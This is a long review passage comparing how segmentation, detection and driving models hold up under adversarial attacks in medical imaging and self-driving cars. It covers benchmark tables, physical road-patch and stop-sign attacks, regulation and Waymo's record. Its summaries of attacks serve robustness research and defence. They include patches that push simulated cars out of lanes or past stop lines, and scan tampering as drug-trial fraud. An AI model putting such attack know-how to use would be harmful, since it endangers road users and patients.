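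IoU and Dice rank models the same way for a single outline, but the rankings may differ when scores are averaged over several scans. A model with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two scans averages 0.50 in IoU and 0.67 in Dice. A model with an IoU of 1.0 on one scan and 0.05 on the other averages 0.53 in IoU but 0.55 in Dice.

### Who might attack a scan

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) looks most closely at financial motives for attacks. Some clinics already choose billing codes to get larger payments from insurers. If an algorithm decided on payment after looking at an image, a clinic could alter the image instead. Drug trials involve more money, and regulators may come to accept an algorithm's measurements as evidence that a drug works. Segmentation models would be a suitable target for fraud in these trials, because making treated patients' tumours measure a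 few per cent smaller would make the drug look better. These attackers supply the images themselves, so they don't have to break into any computer system.

The risk of an intruder in the hospital's network is a weaker reason to choose a model for its robustness to small perturbations, because someone who can rewrite stored scans could also swap two patients' scans or edit the written report. Subtle changes help the attacker only if somebody will inspect the image afterwards.

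Most hospitals are more likely to face an unfamiliar scanner, a different protocol or a patient who moves than an adversarial attack. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) accepts that adversarial examples may not matter clinically if nobody attacks, but recommends them for quality assurance as a worst-case test. This again treats adversarial examples as a diagnostic, which needs evidence that models that resist attacks also work well on images from other hospitals.

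### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

The medical counterpart of the 2018 proposal appeared in the same year. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, trained three networks of similar complexity to outline brain structures in MRI scans. One was U-Net, the standard medical design, whose skip connections carry fine detail from the early layers straight to the late ones. SegNet has no skip connections, while DenseNet has both long and short ones. These are the mean Dice scores:

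| Model | Clean | Random MRI-type noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 84.2 | 59.5 | 47.0 |
| U-Net | 86.2 | 75.9 | 45.3 |
| DenseNet | 86.1 | 84.8 | 66.7 |

U-Net and DenseNet were equally accurate on clean scans, but DenseNet scored 21 points higher under attack. Arnab and colleagues would choose between two such models by robustness, and here the noise test would have led to the same choice.

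Paschali and colleagues credit dense blocks and skip connections for the robustness. Skip connections alone can't explain it, because U-Net has them and still did slightly worse under attack than SegNet. The study also used only 27 scans, with a fifth of them held back for testing.

Part of DenseNet's lead comes from the way the researchers attacked it. They used DAG to calculate perturbations on separately trained models, then averaged the results. When the attack aimed to make DenseNet label the whole brain as background, perturbations from SegNet and U-Net left it with scores of 60.0 and 52.8, but those from another DenseNet left it with 41.5. An attacker who knows the design would therefore do more damage than the average score indicates.

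Another, subtler attack only enlarged one brain structure. It could be the worst of the attacks for a hospital because a clinician is less likely to notice it, even though the Dice scores of 65 to 82 it left make it look like the mildest.

### Convolutional, transformer and Mamba models in three dimensions

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison of two CNNs, two networks with transformer encoders (UNETR and SwinUNETR) and two versions of UMamba, all trained from scratch on four datasets. BTCV and AbdomenCT-1k contain abdominal CT scans, ACDC contains heart MRI, and Hecktor contains scans of head and neck tumours. UMamba's Mamba layers pass information along a sequence step by step, so they can connect distant parts of a scan with less computation than self-attention.

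The table shows Dice scores on clean scans and after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The score after PGD is the clean score minus the reported average drop.

| Model | BTCV | AbdomenCT-1k | ACDC | Hecktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet (CNN) | 75.7 → 32.1 | 76.8 → 29.1 | 85.5 → 21.4 | 73.9 → 34.1 |
| SegResNet (CNN) | 80.8 → 20.1 | 80.9 → 17.4 | 89.7 → 20.4 | 74.7 → 33.0 |
| UNETR | 72.5 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 44.8 | 76.4 → 22.3 | 72.4 → 34.9 |
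| SwinUNETR | 78.1 → 55.0 | 79.3 → 47.0 | 84.2 → 21.7 | 71.6 → 34.1 |
| UMamba-B | 78.4 → 30.1 | 81.1 → 18.2 | 88.2 → 25.0 | 73.5 → 34.3 |
| UMamba-E | 77.1 → 29.5 | 78.1 → 23.6 | 80.9 → 25.0 | 72.2 → 34.3 |

Choosing a medical segmentation model by clean accuracy alone can select the one least robust to attack. SegResNet had the best clean score on three datasets and the second best on the other, but it had the lowest score under PGD on all four.

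The rest of the ranking depends on the dataset. The transformers led by about 16 points or more on abdominal CT. The Mamba models led by about three points on heart MRI, and all six models scored within two points of each other on Hecktor.

The transformers' lead on abdominal CT may also be partly due to a weak attack. On BTCV, UNETR scored 51.0 after a single step of FGSM, and another 19 steps of PGD lowered its score by only three points. SegResNet's score fell from 60.0 under FGSM to 20.1 under PGD. Either the transformers are harder to attack within this budget, or the search got stuck on them. Malik and colleagues didn't run the longer attacks that would help to distinguish these explanations.

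They did run a different attack, VAFA, which alters the scan's frequency components instead of its voxels. A limit called q_max, rather than ε, controls its strength. At a q_max of 30, VAFA reduced all six models' scores on BTCV to between 16 and 27, with the transformers still slightly ahead. At 20, the order was very different, with UNETR lowest at 35.1 and UMamba-B highest at 68.2. UMamba-B lost 10 points at 20 and 62 at 30, a jump so large that the weaker attack may have failed on it.

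The white-box results don't support the abstract's claim that the Mamba models are the most vulnerable. Averaged over four attacks and four datasets, SegResNet lost the most Dice (47.0 points, compared with 43.8 for UMamba-B). Malik and colleagues also measured how far the predicted boundaries moved from the true ones, and here UMamba-B appears worst, with an average increase of 51.8 against SegResNet's 48.6. However, SegResNet's average includes a value of 18.60 that is 88.60 for the same test in another of the paper's tables. With the higher value, its average would be 53.0, and SegResNet would be worst on both measures.

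The Mamba models did look weak against transfer attacks. PGD perturbations calculated on UNet lowered the other models' scores on BTCV by at most 2.3 points, but VAFA perturbations from UNet lowered UNETR's score by 27 points, SegResNet's by 46 and UMamba-E's by 58. A hospital therefore can't rely on keeping its choice of model secret to protect it from attack. Simple defences may not help either. Dietrich and McShannon (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* that cleaning up the input partly countered an attack that added speckle, but no defence they tried significantly improved a U-Net's results against a frequency attack.

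*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical image classifiers and found that perturbations transferred between vision transformers succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 72% to 82% between CNNs. In Malik and colleagues' study, however, transferred attacks harmed UNETR less than any other model on three of four datasets. Both results can be right, because UNETR combines a transformer with a CNN and the tasks differ, but they give little support to a general rule about transformers in medicine.

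### Variants of U-Net

Hospitals are more likely to choose between variants of U-Net than between unrelated families. In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven existing designs and one of their own. The table shows Dice scores for six of the existing designs before an attack, after an ℓ∞ PGD attack, and after SSAH, an attack that concentrates on fine, high-frequency detail.

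| Model | Lung nodules, CT | Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | Liver tumours, MRI | Lung nodules, SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.7 → 37.6 | 83.0 → 37.6 | 76.4 → 21.8 | 35.3 |
| Attention U-Net | 86.9 → 53.4 | 85.2 → 33.6 | 76.7 → 28.3 | 41.1 |
| UNeXt | 84.8 → 15.4 | 86.5 → 28.2 | 65.9 → 5.8 | 15.3 |
| CMUNeXt | 85.3 → 48.5 | 86.9 → 43.4 | 75.3 → 22.2 | 58.4 |
| VM-UNet (Mamba) | 84.7 → 38.6 | 88.7 → 46.5 | 73.3 → 17.9 | 23.9 |
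| U-KAN | 87.1 → 48.8 | 87.9 → 60.8 | 73.5 → 31.2 | 24.8 |

On lung nodules, the six models' clean scores lie within 2.4 points of each other, but their scores under PGD range from 15.4 to 53.4. UNeXt, a lightweight design, scored lowest under every attack on every dataset, including the ℓ2 attacks not shown here, which is a reason to avoid it if robustness matters.

No design was consistently best. Attention U-Net ranked first on lung nodules but fifth of six on thyroid nodules. U-KAN ranked first on thyroid nodules and liver tumours but fell to fourth under SSAH. The Mamba-based VM-UNet ranked second on thyroid nodules and fifth on liver tumours.

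The paper describes its PGD budget only as standard, so its scores can't be compared with those of Malik and colleagues. The lung task was also easier than real screening, because the researchers cropped each image to within ten pixels of the nodule, so the models didn't have to find it before outlining it.

### Training again matters more

Lu and colleagues also trained the plain U-Net adversarially, which raised its Dice score under the ℓ∞ attack on lung nodules from 37.6 to 76.3, well above that of any ordinarily trained design. Adversarial training therefore made more difference than architecture in medical models, as it did in models for everyday photographs.

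The adversarially trained version of Lu and colleagues' own network scored 87.1 under the same attack, almost matching the 87.3 that the ordinarily trained version scored on clean images. Such a small loss is unusual, and a stronger attack might well reveal a larger one.

In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) built a stronger test by adapting AutoAttack to three-dimensional scans. They used it on the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of 2,633 scans of organs and tumours. Its black-box component, Square Attack, consistently found adversarial scans, though it took far more computing than the gradient attacks. Another component, FAB, found none, and Daza and colleagues suspect it doesn't suit segmentation. AutoAttack's improved version of PGD did much more damage than ordinary PGD at every budget they tried, which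 is another reason for caution about the PGD scores above.

Daza and colleagues compared their own network, ROG, with nnU-Net, a leading medical system that adapts a U-Net to each dataset. On clean scans nnU-Net was better, with a mean Dice score of 75 against ROG's 69. In one adversarially perturbed liver scan, nnU-Net's outlines broke into fragments and omitted the tumour, while ROG's hardly changed.

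"Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation" recommends ROG as more reliable than nnU-Net, but the ROG model in its example was adversarially trained and the nnU-Net model was not. ROG was also easy to attack when trained ordinarily, so the example is weak evidence about which architecture is more robust. Adversarial training helped most with large or well-defined structures, such as the liver and the left atrium of the heart.

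### Medical versions of Segment Anything

Several groups have fine-tuned the Segment Anything Model for medicine by continuing its training on scans. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, on simulated image damage, not adversarial attacks. The damage included noise, blur and faults of particular devices, such as reflections in an endoscope and uneven brightness in MRI. Nine of the 15 most harmful kinds of damage were specific to medicine, so the standard corruption tests for photographs would have missed them.

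The method of fine-tuning mattered more than the choice of model. Models lost an average of 2.5 IoU points after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and 4.8 after LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The method also changed which model was more robust to general damage such as noise and blur. SAM-Med2D lost slightly less than MedSAM after full fine-tuning (1.9 points against 2.1) but about twice as much after LoRA (5.1 against 2.5). A ranking of models before fine-tuning could therefore mislead a hospital that plans to fine-tune its choice with LoRA.

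The way a user marks the target can matter even more. In *RobustMedSAM* (2026), MedSAM had a Dice score of 20 when the user marked the target with a point, while a modified version scored 72. Both scored about 80 in a supplementary comparison, so MedSAM's low score probably has more to do with the prompt than with damage to the image.

Attackers can also use the public model from which a medical model was fine-tuned. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) reports an attack on a version of SAM fine-tuned for abdominal CT. The attack used only the public SAM, without access to the medical model or its training data. Changing pixel values by at most 10 colour levels reduced the medical model's Dice score from 81.9 to 5.2.

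Malik and colleagues found that SAM-Med3D, a large medical model, resisted transferred attacks better than models trained on one dataset. But those attacks were generated using unrelated networks, so the result doesn't show how well SAM-Med3D would resist an attacker who has a closely related model.

### Robustness across hospitals

A direct test of the diagnostic argument would rank architectures under attack, then rank them again on images from a hospital that supplied no training images. The nearest comparison comes from colonoscopy. In *PolypDB*, Jha, Tomar and colleagues (2024) collected 3,934 polyp images from Norway, Sweden and Vietnam. They tested eight models on clean images and under FGSM, then retrained them with federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own images and shares only the weights. The table gives mIoU on ordinary white-light images, with normal training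 in the first two columns and federated training in the last three.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | Hanoi | Stockholm | Bærum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFormer-L | 88.2 | 58.3 | 94.3 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| PVT-CASCADE | 87.3 | 60.4 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| DuAT | 87.0 | 54.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 86.5 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| CaraNet | 85.8 | 53.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| PraNet | 85.7 | 57.3 | 93.3 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
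| TGANet | 85.4 | 44.1 | 93.1 | 82.9 | 86.6 |
| U-Net | 74.5 | 9.9 | 80.7 | 65.1 | 56.8 |

U-Net ranked last in every column, and its score varied most between hospitals. Either the attack or the clean test alone would have been enough to rule it out.

Among the other models, results under the FGSM attack predicted the ranking at the three hospitals no better than clean accuracy did. The rank correlation with the hospitals, where 1 means the same order, is 0.90, 0.86 and 0.93 for the clean column and 0.74, 0.62 and 0.93 for the FGSM column. DeepLabV3+, for instance, was sixth under attack but third in Stockholm.

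This is a lenient test, because all three hospitals supplied training images. Stockholm supplied only 30 white-light images in total, so the ranking of models on its images is especially uncertain. FGSM is also a weak attack, and the ranking under it depends on the measure. SSFormer-L ranked second by IoU but fifth by Dice, possibly because of averaging or a misprint.

*Polyp-E* (2024) edited colonoscopy images to change the size and position of the polyps. Models that were more accurate on the original images also tended to handle the edited ones better. So far, the polyp studies give a hospital little reason to test models with adversarial attacks instead of on its own images.

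### nnU-Net and the importance of configuration

nnU-Net sets up a fairly ordinary U-Net for each dataset without manual tuning, and *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models* describes it as still a strong baseline. *The Cost of Consistency* found that recent Segment Anything models, including MedSAM-3, do significantly worse than nnU-Net on three-dimensional scans.

If configuration largely determines accuracy, an engineer can change the architecture without losing much accuracy, which makes it easier to choose an architecture for its robustness. But configuration may also affect robustness, in which case a robustness score measured with one configuration is weak evidence of how robust the same architecture is with another.

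The size of an attack depends on how the scan is prepared. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, where air is −1000 and water is 0. Lu and colleagues kept the range from −1000 to 400 and rescaled it to 0–1, so a budget of 8/255 would allow a change of 44 units. A pipeline that kept a range of only 400 units would allow a change of about 13. Two hospitals could therefore test the same architecture at 8/255 with attacks that differ more than threefold in physical size. Medical comparisons would be easier to interpret if they gave the budget in the scanner's units.

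Some evidence suggests that the choice of architecture can improve robustness. *RobMedNAS* describes an automated search for networks that turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. The search found a design that was more accurate and more robust than a hand-designed U-Net, without adversarial training. The design stayed robust when retrained on different data and from different starting weights, a check missing from most of the comparisons above. However, the task was image synthesis, so it is unclear whether such a search would work as well for segmentation.

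### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats attacks on medical software mainly as a cybersecurity issue. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to plan how to find and fix security weaknesses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, the use of inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats makers should consider. It doesn't prescribe a particular attack for testing or a minimum score, and FDA guidance is not binding.

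The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software makers to manage risks, including those to information security, but doesn't mention adversarial examples. The AI Act of 2024 mentions them and requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. AI medical software counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. These duties were originally set to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. As adopted, the Act sets no perturbation budget or pass mark and doesn't require makers to compare architectures.

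## Tests of whole vehicles and records from the road

Software for tracking, sensor fusion, planning and control processes a segmentation map before the car acts on it, and each stage can correct an error or pass it on. A robustness score therefore matters to a carmaker only to the extent that segmentation errors affect steering or braking. Few researchers have measured this effect. Most vehicle-level studies test sign detectors, or networks that turn camera images straight into a driving path, so their results apply to segmentation only by analogy.

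### How an error travels through a driving system

In a modular driving system, each task has its own software. Perception combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar into a list of objects and an outline of the drivable surface. A tracker links the objects from frame to frame, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller converts these into steering and braking.

Tracking compensates for brief detection errors. A common type of tracker starts following an object after H consecutive detections and drops it after R consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 60% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the pedestrian is hidden in all of any given six frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. With R = 40, the chance for 40 frames is about one in 750 million. Real misses tend to come in runs because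 neighbouring frames look alike, so long gaps are more common than this calculation suggests. A poster that stays in view, or a perturbation in every frame, can also cause the same error for long enough to make the tracker drop the object.

Other sensors help more with some segmentation errors than with others. If a model labels a parked lorry as road, lidar still detects a solid object there, but it helps less with the colour of a traffic light. A stored map can show where a lane usually runs, but not that cones closed it this morning.

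A small error can pass through every stage if it looks plausible. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator with two cars that shared lidar data. The test was closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what its sensors recorded next. One car sent false position data, with an error of at most half a metre. Depending on the direction of the error, the other car braked on a clear road or failed to brake for a stopped vehicle. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The false data concerned boxes around vehicles, not pixel labels.

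The planner's reaction also depends on where an error is. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares segmentations of two street scenes after discounting errors along object edges and outside the area that matters for driving. The segmentation with 86% pixel accuracy contained an unsafe error, while the one with 84% did not. Two examples are too few to show how often the more accurate segmentation is the less safe one.

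Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched systematically for perception errors that score well but still cause a collision. They first removed one vehicle from the planner's input for a whole simulated drive, then looked for the shortest disappearance that still caused a collision. Next, they made random changes, keeping those that raised the perception score without preventing the collision. They found high-scoring inputs that made two different planners fail. These failures were isolated, so most similar errors would have done no harm. The researchers inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, so the tests don't show whether an attacker could produce them by altering an image. The tests also used object boxes rather than segmentation masks.

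### Lane keeping with a segmentation model

The closest vehicle-level test of the 2018 proposal is on lane detection. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) compared four models, one from each main type. SCNN is a segmentation model that decides whether each pixel belongs to a lane line. UltraFast picks one point per image row, PolyLaneNet fits a curve, and LaneATT adjusts a set of straight template lines.

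They first measured accuracy on still images, counting a lane point as correct if it lay within 20 pixels of its true position. Then they connected each model to the steering software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and simulated 40 attacks on highways. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, it moved the car 0.735 metres in the intended direction, far enough to touch the line of a 3.6-metre-wide lane. The table shows results for a patterned patch on the road and for a painted line.

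| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, line | Driving failures, clean | Attack success, patch | Attack success, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 78% | 20% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 89% | 58% | 72% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 58% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 68% | 5% | 48% | 30% |

Under the patch attack, SCNN had the best accuracy but tied with LaneATT for the worst driving result. Under the painted-line attack, LaneATT had both the best accuracy and the worst driving result. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate model on clean images, kept the car in its lane most often. Sato and Chen attribute this mismatch to the accuracy measure. A detected line that runs parallel to the real one but 25 pixels away scores zero, although a car could follow it safely. The measure also gives distant points as much weight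 as points just in front of the car.

The reversal is not clear-cut, because the three other models failed in 20% to 30% of drives even without an attack. All four models were trained on one image collection and tested on scenes from another, so PolyLaneNet may simply have handled unfamiliar images better. It also tends to predict straight lines, which suits highways. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. If accuracy under attack is divided by clean accuracy, as in the main results of the 2018 comparison, PolyLaneNet ranks first under both attacks in the table. The study tested only one model of each type, so it cannot show whether segmentation is more or less robust than other approaches to lane detection.

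In a follow-up, Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, measured driving by the car's largest distance from the lane centre:

deviation = max over t of |Lₜ − Cₜ|

Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t, and Cₜ is the position of the lane centre. Without an attack, they report correlations of −0.55 or stronger between standard scores and driving, and conclude that higher-scoring models may drive worse. A larger deviation means worse driving, so a negative correlation would normally mean that higher-scoring models drive better. They presumably reversed the scale first. Under attack, they found no significant correlation.

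They also devised a measure that takes less computation. It applies the model's output for one frame, then assumes perfect lane detection for the rest of a short simulated drive. Its correlation with the full simulation was at least 0.38 in every test. A carmaker could calculate a similar measure for every segmentation model on its shortlist.

Steering control does not necessarily correct an error in lane detection. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a road patch made a simulated car hit a barrier or a truck from all 18 starting positions. The car first steered towards the true lane centre, then followed the false lane. A controller can correct the car's position relative to the detected lane, but it has no separate measurement of where the lane is.

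Planning software that accounts for uncertainty can reduce the effect of an attack. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes a planner and controller that adapt to the lane detector's uncertainty. They cut a deviation of more than 1.5 metres by about 67%, to roughly half a metre, which would probably keep the car within a normal highway lane. The method depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, but de Jorge and colleagues found that segmentation models' confidence became much less reliable in bad weather.

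### Hidden stop signs and pedestrians

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied object detection, not segmentation, but they compared component and vehicle results unusually directly. They filmed printed stop signs carrying published attack patterns at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They calculated how often a detector missed the sign at each distance, then dropped detections at the same rates in a simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers.

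The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the distances, but none made the car overrun the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. Under one of the attacks, the detector still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it in time.

The highest component figure overstates the attack's effect. The detector, YOLO v2, never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres and usually missed it between 15 and 20. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

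Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where a missed sign affects whether the car can stop. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign and the share of runs in which the car overran the line.

| Detector | Missed, original attack | Missed, redesigned attack | Overran at 25 mph | Overran at 30 mph | Overran at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
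| YOLO v2 | 71% | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53% | 70% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41% | 62% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The overrun figures are for the redesigned attacks, and the 10% figure required a further adjustment. Dashes mark speeds the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop for a clean sign. The miss rate rose by less than 22 percentage points for every detector, but the violation rate rose from zero to as much as 100%. Average performance over all frames evidently predicts the outcome poorly when only some frames affect it.

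Even the original attacks caused failures in some systems. With a gentler braking limit, one of them caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A printed T-shirt pattern, before any redesign, led to collisions with pedestrians in an average of 47% of runs. The paper's finding that earlier attacks had no vehicle-level effect is therefore limited to stop signs under one set of conditions. Each combination of detector and speed also had only ten runs, and zero failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

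A system without tracking has less protection. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car braked with constant force when a detector's confidence in a stop sign passed a threshold. The car stopped for a normal sign but drove past an attacked one.

For segmentation, the corresponding measurement would be how long a pedestrian stays missing from the pixel map while the car can still stop. A dataset's mIoU does not measure this, because it is calculated without using the order of the frames or the distance to each person.

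### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial recognition system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at a security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues studied four recent car models from leading brands to see whether such results hold for other cars.

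Researchers reproduced three published attacks for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs, and prepared each on two publicly available detectors. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, with three runs each. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models.

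Three of the four cars stored a sign's type and position after detecting it. A sign shown for one second was still stored a minute later. This storage makes it harder for an attack to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds half the time. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed all ten times, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, while making a false sign appear takes only one success, which has a probability of about 99.9%.

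Memory does not explain all the failed attacks, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. More likely, most patterns did not transfer to the cars' unknown detectors, as with the segmentation patches that Shekhar and colleagues tested.

The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour, for safety. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour. The slow approach gave the detector many more chances to recognise the sign, so hiding attacks could succeed more often in normal traffic. The experiments tested only sign recognition and did not check whether a car would brake or steer wrongly.

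### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands without a separate segmentation model. If carmakers adopt such networks, engineers may no longer have a segmentation architecture to choose.

It is unclear how common separate segmentation models still are in production cars. In 2022, Sato and Chen described modular designs as the industry standard for lane centring, and cited reverse engineering that had found a segmentation-based lane detector in a Tesla Model S. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) describe a move from modular to end-to-end systems. There seems to be no public count of how many 2026 production cars still run a separate segmentation model, and carmakers rarely publish their software, which makes it harder to inspect than research systems.

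Segmentation can also be a training task inside a larger network. *PLOP* (2020) describes a planner trained to label pixels and predict paths. When trained without the labelling task, it drove worse in closed-loop tests and made sideways errors in sharp turns and on a roundabout. Testing the pixel labels of such a network would not show how robust its driving is, because the planned path may depend on other features.

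In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. A pattern on the road made all three stop the car. Patterns designed to change the steering misled the networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars still followed their lanes.

Simple rules accounted for much of this difference. If the path predicted by TCP or NEAT points too far from the next GPS route point, the program steers towards the route point instead. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT kept to its turn even without the rules, probably because of its controller. The researchers calculated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. No rule overrode unnecessary stops,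 which can be dangerous in fast traffic. The researchers also disabled lighting effects on the patterns, which removed one difficulty that a real attacker would face.

Sahu and colleagues tested the agents Transfuser and Interfuser, which use lidar as well as cameras. They disturbed only the camera images, using simulated blur, simulated electromagnetic interference, or faint ghost objects within an ℓ∞ bound. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

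| Camera disturbance | Frames affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | all | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Strong interference | all | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

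Continuous blur made both agents fail even though their lidar still worked, so a second sensor doesn't guarantee that a system can do without the first. The smaller differences in score mean little because a single collision with another vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60, and all the tests used the same 1,130-metre route. Interfuser scored higher in some disturbed runs than in the clean run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, but one route is too little evidence to rank the two designs.

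Subtle perturbations can also affect planners that choose from a set of possible paths. *Off the Rails* (2026) shows attacks that make DiffusionDrive, a recent planner, choose an unsafe path. In the published examples, the planned path leads into the vehicle ahead, off the road or into the wrong lane, though the camera images look almost unchanged. A separate, robust segmentation model would help only if other software used its output to reject the path.

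### Vision-language models

Some developers want cars to use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, studied how blur, darkness and blocked areas affect both these models and segmentation. They conclude that segmentation scores poorly predict whether a vision-language model will mention pedestrians or judge correctly that it is safe to proceed.

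The segmentation and vision-language models in this experiment processed the same damaged images separately. The vision-language models never received the segmentation maps, so the experiment doesn't show segmentation errors spreading to language. None of the damage was adversarial. One vision-language model, CLIP, omitted at least one safety-critical object even in 94% of clean scenes. Its rate of wrong safety judgements rose from 58% to 78% in severe darkness but fell to 24% under moderate blur. Another, Qwen2-VL, was wrong on all the clean images by the study's measure, mainly because only 4% of its answers contained a clear decision.

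DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer have identical mIoU values under five of the nine kinds of damage, although their clean scores are 77 and 66. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the segmentation scores need checking. The study gives engineers a reason to test a vision-language model directly, but little help in choosing a segmentation model.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the largest body of road evidence considered here. According to Fortune's November 2026 article "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about the whole service, though it is the company's own analysis and depends on whether the human drivers are a fair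 comparison.

A fleet can perform well on average and still fail in specific situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (Carscoops, November 2026).

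The freeway incidents concern robustness to unusual conditions, not to adversarial perturbations. A construction closure can expose a fault in segmentation, the map or the planner, and the car's behaviour alone doesn't show which one failed.

Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a crash or recall to an adversarial perturbation, whereas construction sites have caused a documented problem for driverless cars. The lack of reports is weak evidence that perturbations have never caused a crash, because investigators would need the camera recordings and a reason to look for an attack. A perturbation inserted into the camera signal would leave nothing at the scene.

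### How many miles a safety claim needs

If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a given kind of event to show with 95% confidence that the event happens less than once per 100 million miles. After 270 million event-free miles, the upper limit on the rate is 1.1 per 100 million. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. Any major software update weakens the calculation, because miles driven with the old version count only if the new one is at least as safe.

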